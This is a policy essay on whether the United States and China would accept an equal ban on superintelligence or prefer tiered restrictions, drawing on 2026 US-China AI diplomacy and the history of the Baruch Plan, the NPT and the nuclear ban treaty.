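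Whether both states would sign a lasting ban depends on which one is more confident that racing is safe. Suppose the leader thinks racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the follower thinks 15%. At a gap of 0.2 and C = 5, the follower would sign the ban but the leader would refuse. If the beliefs are reversed, both would sign. But the follower would then see little danger in a secret project and have a strong reason to cheat, so the leader would demand close inspection.

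States may also hide how much risk they see. In the earlier bargaining example, the follower paid the leader 2 units for an equal ban. If the leader privately expects a 20% chance of ruin without a treaty, its outside option is worth 4 instead of 5. If the follower learned this, the Nash payment would fall to 1.5. A leader that fears ruin therefore has a reason to seem confident while it bargains, but the follower may then conclude that the leader intends to race, and start racing too.

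## What the United States and China have said and done

Neither government has disclosed how much it fears an AI catastrophe or values winning the AI race, so the best evidence is how each has behaved. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. If leading states prefer tiered restrictions, we would expect Washington to have accepted equal rules where it had little to lose, and to have worked to keep its advantage where equal rules would have meant giving up a lot.

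### Three summits

The first meeting was in Beijing in May. Lawder reported for Reuters that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious software vulnerabilities, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to attack the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. He said Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead, and he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead.

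According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. It called the countries "two leading AI powers" that should promote AI's development and improve its governance. The Chinese account didn't mention a protocol or an American lead.

By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations (Asia Times, 2026). People on each side thus attributed the other's interest in talks to their own side's strength. If the two governments believe this, their optimism could rule out any deal acceptable to both.

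Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the closest either leader came in 2026 to making the argument for tiers, which gives the same reason for objecting to limits.

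The White House also announced that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence," or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's own statements still mostly refer to AI. An American official who talks about SI may therefore mean any advanced AI, including models already on sale. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is the American name for the AI dialogue, and its existence doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over systems far beyond human ability.

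The third meeting was in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimum guardrails but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. In the other, SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," which would still allow it to act alone in minor ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

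The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a military pledge. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." It also reports that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. But at the APEC meeting on the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

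### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two countries agreed in September to hold another round of the dialogue, but it is unclear whether they did. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during the September trade talks as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's list gave November as the date of the next one. The White House said it would be "by November," as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

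On October 8 a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, no separate date had been set for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that a separate round had taken place.

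The incident channel was also unfinished. According to EconoTimes, the governments hadn't said who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report, or how each should respond to an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A dialogue between the two countries would not have slowed either one down, even if it had met on schedule. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent's plan was to exchange methods for testing models before release and included no commitment to slow development.

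### The chip rule

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued its latest chip rule, which targets Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the US-China détente. The administration evidently thought the rule was worth some risk to the summit.

After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He clearly considered the lead valuable (premise 1), but his reason was the danger from models that already exist, not a race to superintelligence. A government with this worry could accept a ban on superintelligence alone, because American laboratories could keep improving their defenses. A treaty that stopped all large training runs would be harder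 to accept, because it would stop those improvements while leaving the existing Chinese models in circulation.

The United States has also been building something like an allied tier. It signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked Mao about the agreement shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

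The United States still allows China to buy some advanced AI chips. In May it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip, and in November Bessent said this was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a license. If the US government cared only about the gap with China, it would block all AI chip sales there, and it would allow sales of Nvidia's best chip if sales were all that mattered to it. In Grieco's formula, the United States' k therefore seems to be above zero but not extremely high.

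### What each act does to the lead

The acts differ in whom they restrict and in how much of the lead they cost the United States.

| Act | Main effect | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against non-state actors (May) | Keeps a capability from third parties | Almost none |
| Licensed sales of H200 chips | Give China some computing power | Some |
| Incident channel (September) | Binds both equally | Small, since each may have to admit accidents |
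| Dialogue on testing (September) | Binds neither | Small, depending on what they exchange |
| Chip rule (November) | Preserves a lead over China | None |
| Human involvement in major military action (November) | Binds both equally | Little |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Unclear until someone defines them | Unclear |

The May protocol applies to criminals and terrorists, not to other states, although it resembles a shared top tier. Almost any government would support it, and France could do so without accepting a lower status.

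The military pledge is the best example of an equal rule. Neither country has to stop training models, give up chips or admit inspectors. Each can still use AI to find targets and plan operations, as long as a person approves major operations. The country with the better AI might lose slightly more, because it would gain more from letting a system act at machine speed. But the leader can easily accept that, and an outsider would struggle to catch a violation anyway, since an attack that a human approved may look exactly like one that nobody approved.

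The pledge does show that Washington will accept the same rule as China if it has to give up little. None of the equal arrangements of 2026 required American laboratories to give up anything important, and the measure with the greatest effect on relative power was the chip rule, which Washington imposed alone. The argument for tiers predicts this pattern, but one would expect roughly the same from a government that would sign an equal ban if it trusted the inspectors and wouldn't give up its lead before then.

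### China as a follower

Many of China's statements are also what one would expect of a state that is behind. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). In practice, that would mean fewer chip controls. In July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The foreign ministry also wants global AI governance to run mainly through the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An American lead in chips would matter less at the UN than in talks between the two countries, and many of China's 28 partners would have a say.

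The argument also implies that China, as a follower, should be calling for an equal ban, since the follower in the worked example ranked one first at any k. But none of China's statements around the three summits proposed that everyone stop short of superintelligence. Keeping AI under human control is a much weaker demand, because a state could meet it by building a superintelligence that obeys its government.

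China may expect to catch up, in which case a ban would stop it from building something it hopes to have. It may not want foreign inspectors in its data centers, or it may think superintelligence is too far off to negotiate over. It may also think a ban is unattainable and prefer to focus on getting the chip controls loosened. If any of these is true, the payoffs in the example are wrong for China, and the United States may not be the only obstacle to an equal ban.

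### Other explanations

Even if American conduct fits the argument for tiers, it may have another cause, such as commercial interest. In May Bessent said the United States didn't want to "stifle innovation" and wanted as much of both innovation and safety as it could get. American companies would lose a great deal of business under a strict training limit, and a government that wanted to protect them would oppose one even if China were no threat. But commercial interest doesn't explain the chip rule well, because Nvidia and foreign data centers lose customers under it. American policy may instead be a compromise between departments that doesn't follow from any single ranking of treaties. Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down.

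Trump might also dislike international regulation itself. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States could have signed without giving up any chips, and it had already agreed to exchange incident alerts with China, so protecting its lead doesn't explain its absence very well. China may have stayed out for a different reason, since a declaration by six countries isn't the UN process it says it wants.

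If hostility to international rules is the main explanation, the argument for tiers is wrong about what the United States would prefer. An AI version of the NPT would also need an international agency, so Washington might refuse it along with the ban. It would rather have no treaty and keep its advantage through export controls. But Trump has accepted bilateral arrangements with China while rejecting global ones, so the two leading states could still reach an agreement that others could join later.

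Distrust could produce much the same conduct as a desire for superiority. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hold back even these. Bessent warned before Shenzhen that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide." An American government that would accept an equal ban in principle but expected China to cheat would talk, share a little and keep its chip controls. Observers could tell the two motives apart only if better inspection became available, which should make a distrustful government more willing to sign a ban but not one that wanted superiority for its own sake.

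No government appears to have formally offered the United States or China an equal ban on superintelligence, with limits, inspectors and terms for leaving. That is the simplest explanation for why neither has agreed to one, and it means their policies so far do not show that they prefer tiered restrictions to an equal ban. In 2026, the United States was choosing between racing with chip controls and racing without them, or perhaps between racing and slowing down alone.

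### How much the evidence should count

The worked example shows why the chip rule reveals little about whether a leader would accept an equal ban. Suppose again that controls raise the leader's payoff without a treaty from 5 to 6 and lower the follower's from 1 to 0. A leader with k = 0.1 values the race at 6.6 with controls and 5.4 without them. A leader with k = 1 values it at 12 with controls and 9 without them. Both would impose the controls, but only the first would give them up for an equal ban worth 8.

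The controls may still make a refusal more likely. They lower the value of k above which the leader refuses the ban from 0.75 to about 0.33, because the ban now gives the leader only 2 more units than the race and removes a lead of 6. A government that tightened its controls to strengthen its negotiating position could end up with less reason to negotiate.

Public statements are somewhat more informative than chip controls, but they have similar limits, since a government that would accept an equal ban might also make them. An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. An observer starts out thinking that Washington is equally likely to accept or refuse an equal ban if no other treaty is available. If a government that would accept the ban has a 90% chance of tightening chip controls, and one that would refuse has a 95% chance, the new chip rule should raise the observer's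 estimate of a refusal only from 50% to about 51%. If their chances of publicly rejecting global regulation are 60% and 90% respectively, Trump's speech alone should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%.

The speech is weak evidence because Trump may have sounded unwilling only as a bargaining tactic, and because his meaning is unclear. If SI is only the administration's word for AI, he was rejecting broad rules for a whole industry, and someone could reject those and still support a narrow ban on systems that nobody can control. His remark about preserving American leadership is better evidence because he gave a reason, but he was explaining why he was reluctant to add unspecified guardrails, not responding to a proposed ban.

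Joint statements are even harder to interpret. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Their accounts also differed on AI in November, when Bessent called the military pledge a major achievement and the Chinese account left it out. Because of these differences, the wording of either government's account is a poor guide to what the two would sign.

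An act that required a government to risk or give up something would be better evidence. If Washington offered to open a large data center to Chinese inspectors in return for the same access, it would risk part of its lead, which a government determined to stay ahead would be unlikely to do. If Beijing formally proposed an equal ban with inspection, the American reply would be more informative than the speeches of 2026, though Washington could still stall in the hope of better terms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Any definition they give there of their minimum guardrails will be informative mainly if it forbids something that American laboratories were planning to do.

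## How the five nuclear powers gained their exemption and kept it

No government has formally offered the United States an equal ban on superintelligence, but the nuclear powers have faced a similar choice. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an equal ban on them. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union completed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which let them keep their weapons. In 2017 most of the world's governments voted for an equal ban on nuclear weapons, and all five nuclear powers refused to join it.

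### The American offer of 1946

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on June 14, 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onward. The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system and its penalties for cheating were working, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had. Baruch also wanted to suspend the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could use it to escape punishment.

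American officials had reasons to doubt that their nuclear monopoly was worth keeping. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a memo of September 1944 in which the senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The bomb also brought less influence than American officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line toward the Soviet Union until it became clear that the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations, and then adopted a plan for international control. A leading state will accept less in return for giving up its lead if it expects to lose it soon and can't use it in the meantime. Some American officials might come to see a three-month lead in AI that way.

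Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan for countries to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The plan was weak on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, warned in October that Moscow seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

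Both governments then publicly favored a ban with inspectors. They still disagreed about the veto and, more importantly, about which step should come first.

| If the deal collapsed halfway | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Controls first (Baruch) | Still has its bombs, and knows where Soviet uranium is | Has no bomb, and has revealed its resources |
| Destruction first (Gromyko) | Has no bombs, though it knows how to make more | Has given up nothing, and may have a secret project |

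Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through and lost almost nothing. Gromyko's proposal would have removed the American bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet project. American troops were also going home quickly, and OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, notes that Washington wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Baruch said that a country would need "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon.

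The earlier worked example shows why it was hard for the United States to promise credibly that it would destroy its weapons as the last step. A leader with k above 0.75 prefers a race to a completed ban, so it would stop just before destroying its weapons, while a leader with a lower k would go through with it. Truman could not prove which kind of leader the United States was. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would instead have had to trust Stalin to admit inspectors afterward.

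The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the State Department study on which Baruch based the plan, proposed to make a breakdown less one-sided by spreading the authority's reactors and plants across several countries. Each would then have some facilities if the system failed. Baruch kept this idea but warned that a country that seized such a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, so the measure that reassured the follower would also have made cheating faster.

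At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The report concluded, in the Wilson Center's translation of a Soviet copy, that outlawing the weapons alone would not protect countries that complied from those that cheated. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

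Each order of steps was safe for only one side, which was enough to make the plan fail. But it might have failed even with a better order. Stalin had launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that both governments valued the talks partly as propaganda.

The United States' 1946 offer of an equal ban is mixed evidence for the argument about AI. It counts against the claim that a leader would always refuse such a ban, but the United States wanted to keep its lead until the final stage. The Soviet Union doesn't fit the worked example well either, because the follower in that example ranks the ban first, whereas Stalin apparently preferred catching up. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and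 warn that rivals won't think an AI proposal is fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

### Why two rivals cooperated

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had tested bombs too. The superpowers were partly responsible. Both began the nuclear age with a policy of not transferring weapons, but by the late 1950s the policy was breaking down, as Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. Moscow promised to help China get the bomb, and Washington considered sharing weapons with its allies.

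In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, states with nuclear weapons would keep control of them, and other states would not make or acquire any. The resolution contained the two tiers of the later NPT, and it did not ask the nuclear states to reduce their arsenals.

In 1962 both superpowers submitted plans to a conference in Geneva for general and complete disarmament, which would have applied to all countries equally. Neither plan got far, because neither government would disarm without near certainty that the other had too, and no institution could provide that. The two governments found it much easier to agree on a treaty that restricted only other countries.

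*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two older theories to explain the superpowers' cooperation. In one, the NPT is a grand bargain that most states joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. In the other, it is a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both consent and coercion. The superpowers had to coerce the few states that wanted the bomb whatever others did, and they could do so only because most states needed no coercion.

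As a hypothetical example, suppose each superpower gains 10 units of benefit from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and coercing one reluctant state uses up 2 units. Coercing five states then uses up 10 units. If the superpowers split this equally, each comes out 5 units ahead, while one acting alone would only break even. Coercing 20 states uses up 40 units, so even if they split it, each ends up 10 units worse off than if they had let the weapons spread.

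Collusion also protected each superpower from exploitation by the other. If Washington had forced West Germany to go without the bomb while Moscow armed its own allies, the United States would have lost power relative to the Soviet Union. Because both restrained their allies, neither lost power relative to the other, and both gained relative to everyone else. Snidal similarly argues that a deal between two rivals can improve both states' positions against the rest.

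According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers changed course because their newly nuclear allies had become difficult. France defied Washington within NATO, and China broke with Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017). He thinks that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed its policy because Soviet missiles could now reach it. Before then, it could give allies access to its weapons at little risk to itself, but once it was vulnerable, it needed tighter control over anything that might start a nuclear war.

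The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China might cooperate once the spread of dangerous models began to cause trouble for both. The protocol against non-state actors that the two countries discussed in May 2026 would be an early sign of such cooperation. If Nuti is right, they would first have to feel equally vulnerable, and an American government that still hoped for a decisive lead would have less reason to share the top tier. Boudreaux and colleagues also think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

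The evidence can't settle this because mutual vulnerability and trouble with allies arrived in the same few years. Coe and Vaynman do find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. But the cartel made exceptions. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would set the matter aside for now. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, which the theory leaves open.

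### How other states' demands became Article VI

On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they co-chaired. The drafts mentioned disarmament in the preamble but imposed no duty to pursue it, and they left the article on inspection blank. American diplomats began seeking votes, and the State Department used its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* to ask other governments for support.

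According to the ENDC record, India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, answered by quoting President Johnson, who had presented the draft as open "for negotiation by the Conference". Many non-nuclear states wanted to negotiate changes. In 1965 the General Assembly had declared that the treaty should balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. India wanted the same treaty that forbade other states to start making nuclear weapons to require the nuclear powers to stop making them.

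Mexico made the most specific proposal. In September 1967 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, suggested an article that would require the nuclear states to negotiate on a list of measures, including an end to nuclear tests and weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describes how the American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, reworded the proposal until both governments could accept it.

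The final Article VI omits Mexico's list and applies to every party, not specifically to the nuclear powers. In February 1968 Sweden asked for more and got an "early date" for ending the arms race, but no date for disarmament. The draft had already grown from eight articles to eleven by January 1968, and a delegate in the ENDC debate praised it as an improvement, partly because it now covered inspection.

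Washington and Moscow accepted Article VI mainly to win the support of the non-nuclear states. It was a small concession for two states with tens of thousands of warheads between them, since a test ban and an end to the production of bomb material were already on the negotiating agenda. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes the resulting text as general language about disarmament as a long-range goal.

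Most other states accepted the treaty, and 95 governments voted for it in the General Assembly in June 1968. Kumar writes that most of them were known to consider it unbalanced but thought it better than no treaty. In the terms used earlier, they preferred tiers to no agreement, though many would have preferred equality.

India refused to join the NPT. According to the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no choice but to keep the nuclear option open because China and Pakistan were neighbors. Indian governments have usually emphasized the treaty's discrimination instead. IDSA's *NPT@50* argues from archival documents that this objection was largely a cover for national interest. Statements about AI treaties call for similar caution, since a state that trails in AI and condemns tiers may want either an equal ban or a place in the top tier.

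### Exempt from inspection, or outside the treaty

The exemption from compulsory inspection was contentious even among American allies. West Germany, Italy and Japan were building nuclear industries, and they feared that inspections would slow them down and expose commercial secrets while their American and British competitors were not inspected.

In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to international inspectors, except for those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer. By 1989 all five nuclear powers had signed such agreements, but each decides which facilities to make available. A leading AI state could likewise open its ordinary commercial data centers and keep inspectors out of its most advanced projects. Those inspections might reassure competitors about commercial fairness, but they would not show whether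 the state was racing to build superintelligence.

France and China stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France refused to take its seat in the Geneva negotiations, arguing that the treaty would not disarm anyone, but it promised to act as if it were a party. China denounced the treaty as a plot by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. Neither had much to lose by waiting, since both had exploded a bomb before the treaty's cutoff date and could join as nuclear powers whenever they liked.

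Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, because several states with active weapons programs stayed outside it, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. By the early 1990s the treaty was much stronger. The Cold War was over, the discovery of Iraq's secret program had raised fears of proliferation, and a conference in 1995 would decide the treaty's future. China joined in March 1992 and France in August. Of the five nuclear powers, these two had most sharply criticized the exemption that let the five keep their weapons, but they then accepted it for themselves. China might likewise accept a privileged position under tiered AI restrictions, although it now objects to exclusive circles.

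### What the five did with their promise

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so the non-nuclear states had some leverage when it came up for extension in 1995. The United States prepared carefully. In a chapter on those preparations, Selezneva reports that workshop participants recommended recruiting key allies, including Russia, China, Mexico and Egypt, and settling the main disputes with them beforehand.

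The conference extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the five reaffirmed their commitment to disarmament and accepted more frequent reviews. The Acronym Institute records that one of the package's main supporters called it "permanence with accountability". The extension took effect at once, so the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the five later failed to keep their commitments.

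In July 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The opinion was not binding, and critics replied that Article VI requires only negotiation. The Marshall Islands later tried to enforce the duty by suing the nuclear-armed states, but only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The court dismissed all three in 2016 without ruling on whether the defendants had breached the duty.

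The 2000 review conference produced the most detailed promise, a list of thirteen practical steps that included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1968: negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The world's stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986 |
| 1995: complete a test ban, negotiate an end to making bomb material, and pursue reductions | States signed a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force; there is still no treaty on bomb material |
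| 2000: the thirteen steps, which included keeping the treaty against missile defenses and bringing the START II arms treaty into force | The United States left the missile defense treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect |

The five did make large cuts to their arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that all nine nuclear-armed states together held about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, down more than four-fifths from 1986.

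The timing suggests that Article VI was not the main cause of the cuts. The stockpile nearly doubled in the treaty's first 16 years and fell when the Cold War ended. Washington and Moscow no longer needed so many weapons, and maintaining them was expensive. In 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, the two governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty, partly for fear that somebody would lose control of them. Article VI may have helped officials who already wanted cuts, but its effect is hard to separate from these other causes.

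The cuts also left the nuclear powers' relative strength much the same. The United States and Russia reduced their arsenals roughly in step, and in 2025 they still had almost nine-tenths of the world's warheads. A state that cuts from 30,000 warheads to 5,000 keeps its legal status and its ability to destroy an attacker, both of which it would lose by cutting to zero. None of the five has attempted that. Only states outside the five have disarmed completely. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

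Reductions have given way to competition. All five powers are modernizing their arsenals. China's grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 and left the two largest arsenals without a treaty limit. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China.

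China has refused to join arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. Gromyko made a similar argument for the Soviet Union in 1946, before it had nuclear weapons, but China already has them and benefits from the exemption. If China became the junior member of a top tier in AI, it might likewise resist common limits until it had caught up with the United States.

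### The 2026 review conference

On May 22, 2026, an NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes four weeks of talks among 130 states. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

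The Iranian facilities were under international inspection, so a nuclear power had bombed sites that a non-nuclear member had opened to inspectors as the treaty required. The United States and many other governments replied that the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Either way, a state invited to accept the lower tier of an AI treaty might doubt that declaring its data centers would make them safer, since it would also reveal their locations to potential attackers.

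The failure of the 11th NPT Review Conference is weak evidence of a revolt against the five nuclear powers' privileges. It broke down over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over single regional disputes. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that states remain divided over more than Iran, including disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

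The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti reported in June that Russia's foreign ministry did not regard it as a tragedy. The difference in tone is understandable because, since 1995, the treaty has continued whether or not its members agree, so a nuclear power can lose a vote or fail to get a document adopted without losing its exemption.

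### The equal ban that all five refused

Many non-nuclear states, frustrated with Article VI, negotiated a treaty of their own. In July 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids every party to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 but binds only the states that joined. The five nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations.

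The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. They said the treaty was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years, and offered no solution to North Korea's nuclear weapons. In October 2018, all five nuclear powers argued in a joint statement that the ban contradicted the NPT and could undermine it, ignored the security problems that lead states to keep nuclear weapons, and would not eliminate a single warhead.

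Their objection about deterrence would apply to any equal ban. Their complaint that the treaty would eliminate no warheads is weaker, because it was true only as long as they refused to sign. They had more reason to worry about security, since a country that disarmed while its rivals didn't would be in danger. But they could have proposed a ban that took effect only when all nuclear-armed states had joined, with inspection at each stage. They didn't, and France and Britain showed no more interest in such a ban than the two largest powers did.

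This is the clearest case of leading states refusing an equal ban. They already had the NPT, and by refusing the new treaty they kept their exemption under the old one. In the symbols used earlier, they were comparing the ban, B, with tiers, T, and not with N, the outcome without any agreement. Their refusal is strong evidence that T was greater than B, but it is little evidence about N, so it does not show what they would do if the ban were the only treaty on offer.

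Suppose again that T is 8, B is 5 and N is 2, so a leader that cannot get tiers will sign the ban. Once a tiered treaty is in force, that leader will refuse the ban, because it would be giving up 8 for 5. Supporters of an equal ban on superintelligence therefore have reason to be wary of accepting tiers as a first step, even though a tiered treaty might be easier to get. Article VI was supposed to keep the nuclear powers from holding on to their exemption, but it set no penalty for failing to disarm.

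### How well the nuclear case fits superintelligence

The NPT is only one case, and the same five powers accepted equal bans on biological and chemical weapons. Their nuclear exemption therefore does not show on its own that leading states demand a privileged tier for every dangerous technology.

Nuclear weapons also existed before any government proposed to ban them. By 1968 the five powers had military plans and alliances that depended on their arsenals, and disarmament would have meant destroying those arsenals. A superintelligence ban would require the United States to forgo a system that it doesn't have and may never be able to build. People generally give up something they hope to have more easily than something they already have, so an equal ban should be easier to accept now than after the first superintelligence is built.

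The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the period before the first test in July 1945. In 1944, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating international control. Neither did. This suggests that a leading state may refuse restraint even before it has the weapon. But Bohr was asking the two men to reveal a major military secret during a world war, whereas the United States and China are not at war and each knows that the other is developing advanced AI.

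The five also knew that nuclear weapons could deter their rivals, because a state that can retaliate is dangerous to attack even if its rival has more warheads. It isn't clear that superintelligence would create a similar balance. Two systems might deter each other, or the first might disable the second before it was finished. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, a shared top tier would be much less stable than the one the NPT recognized.

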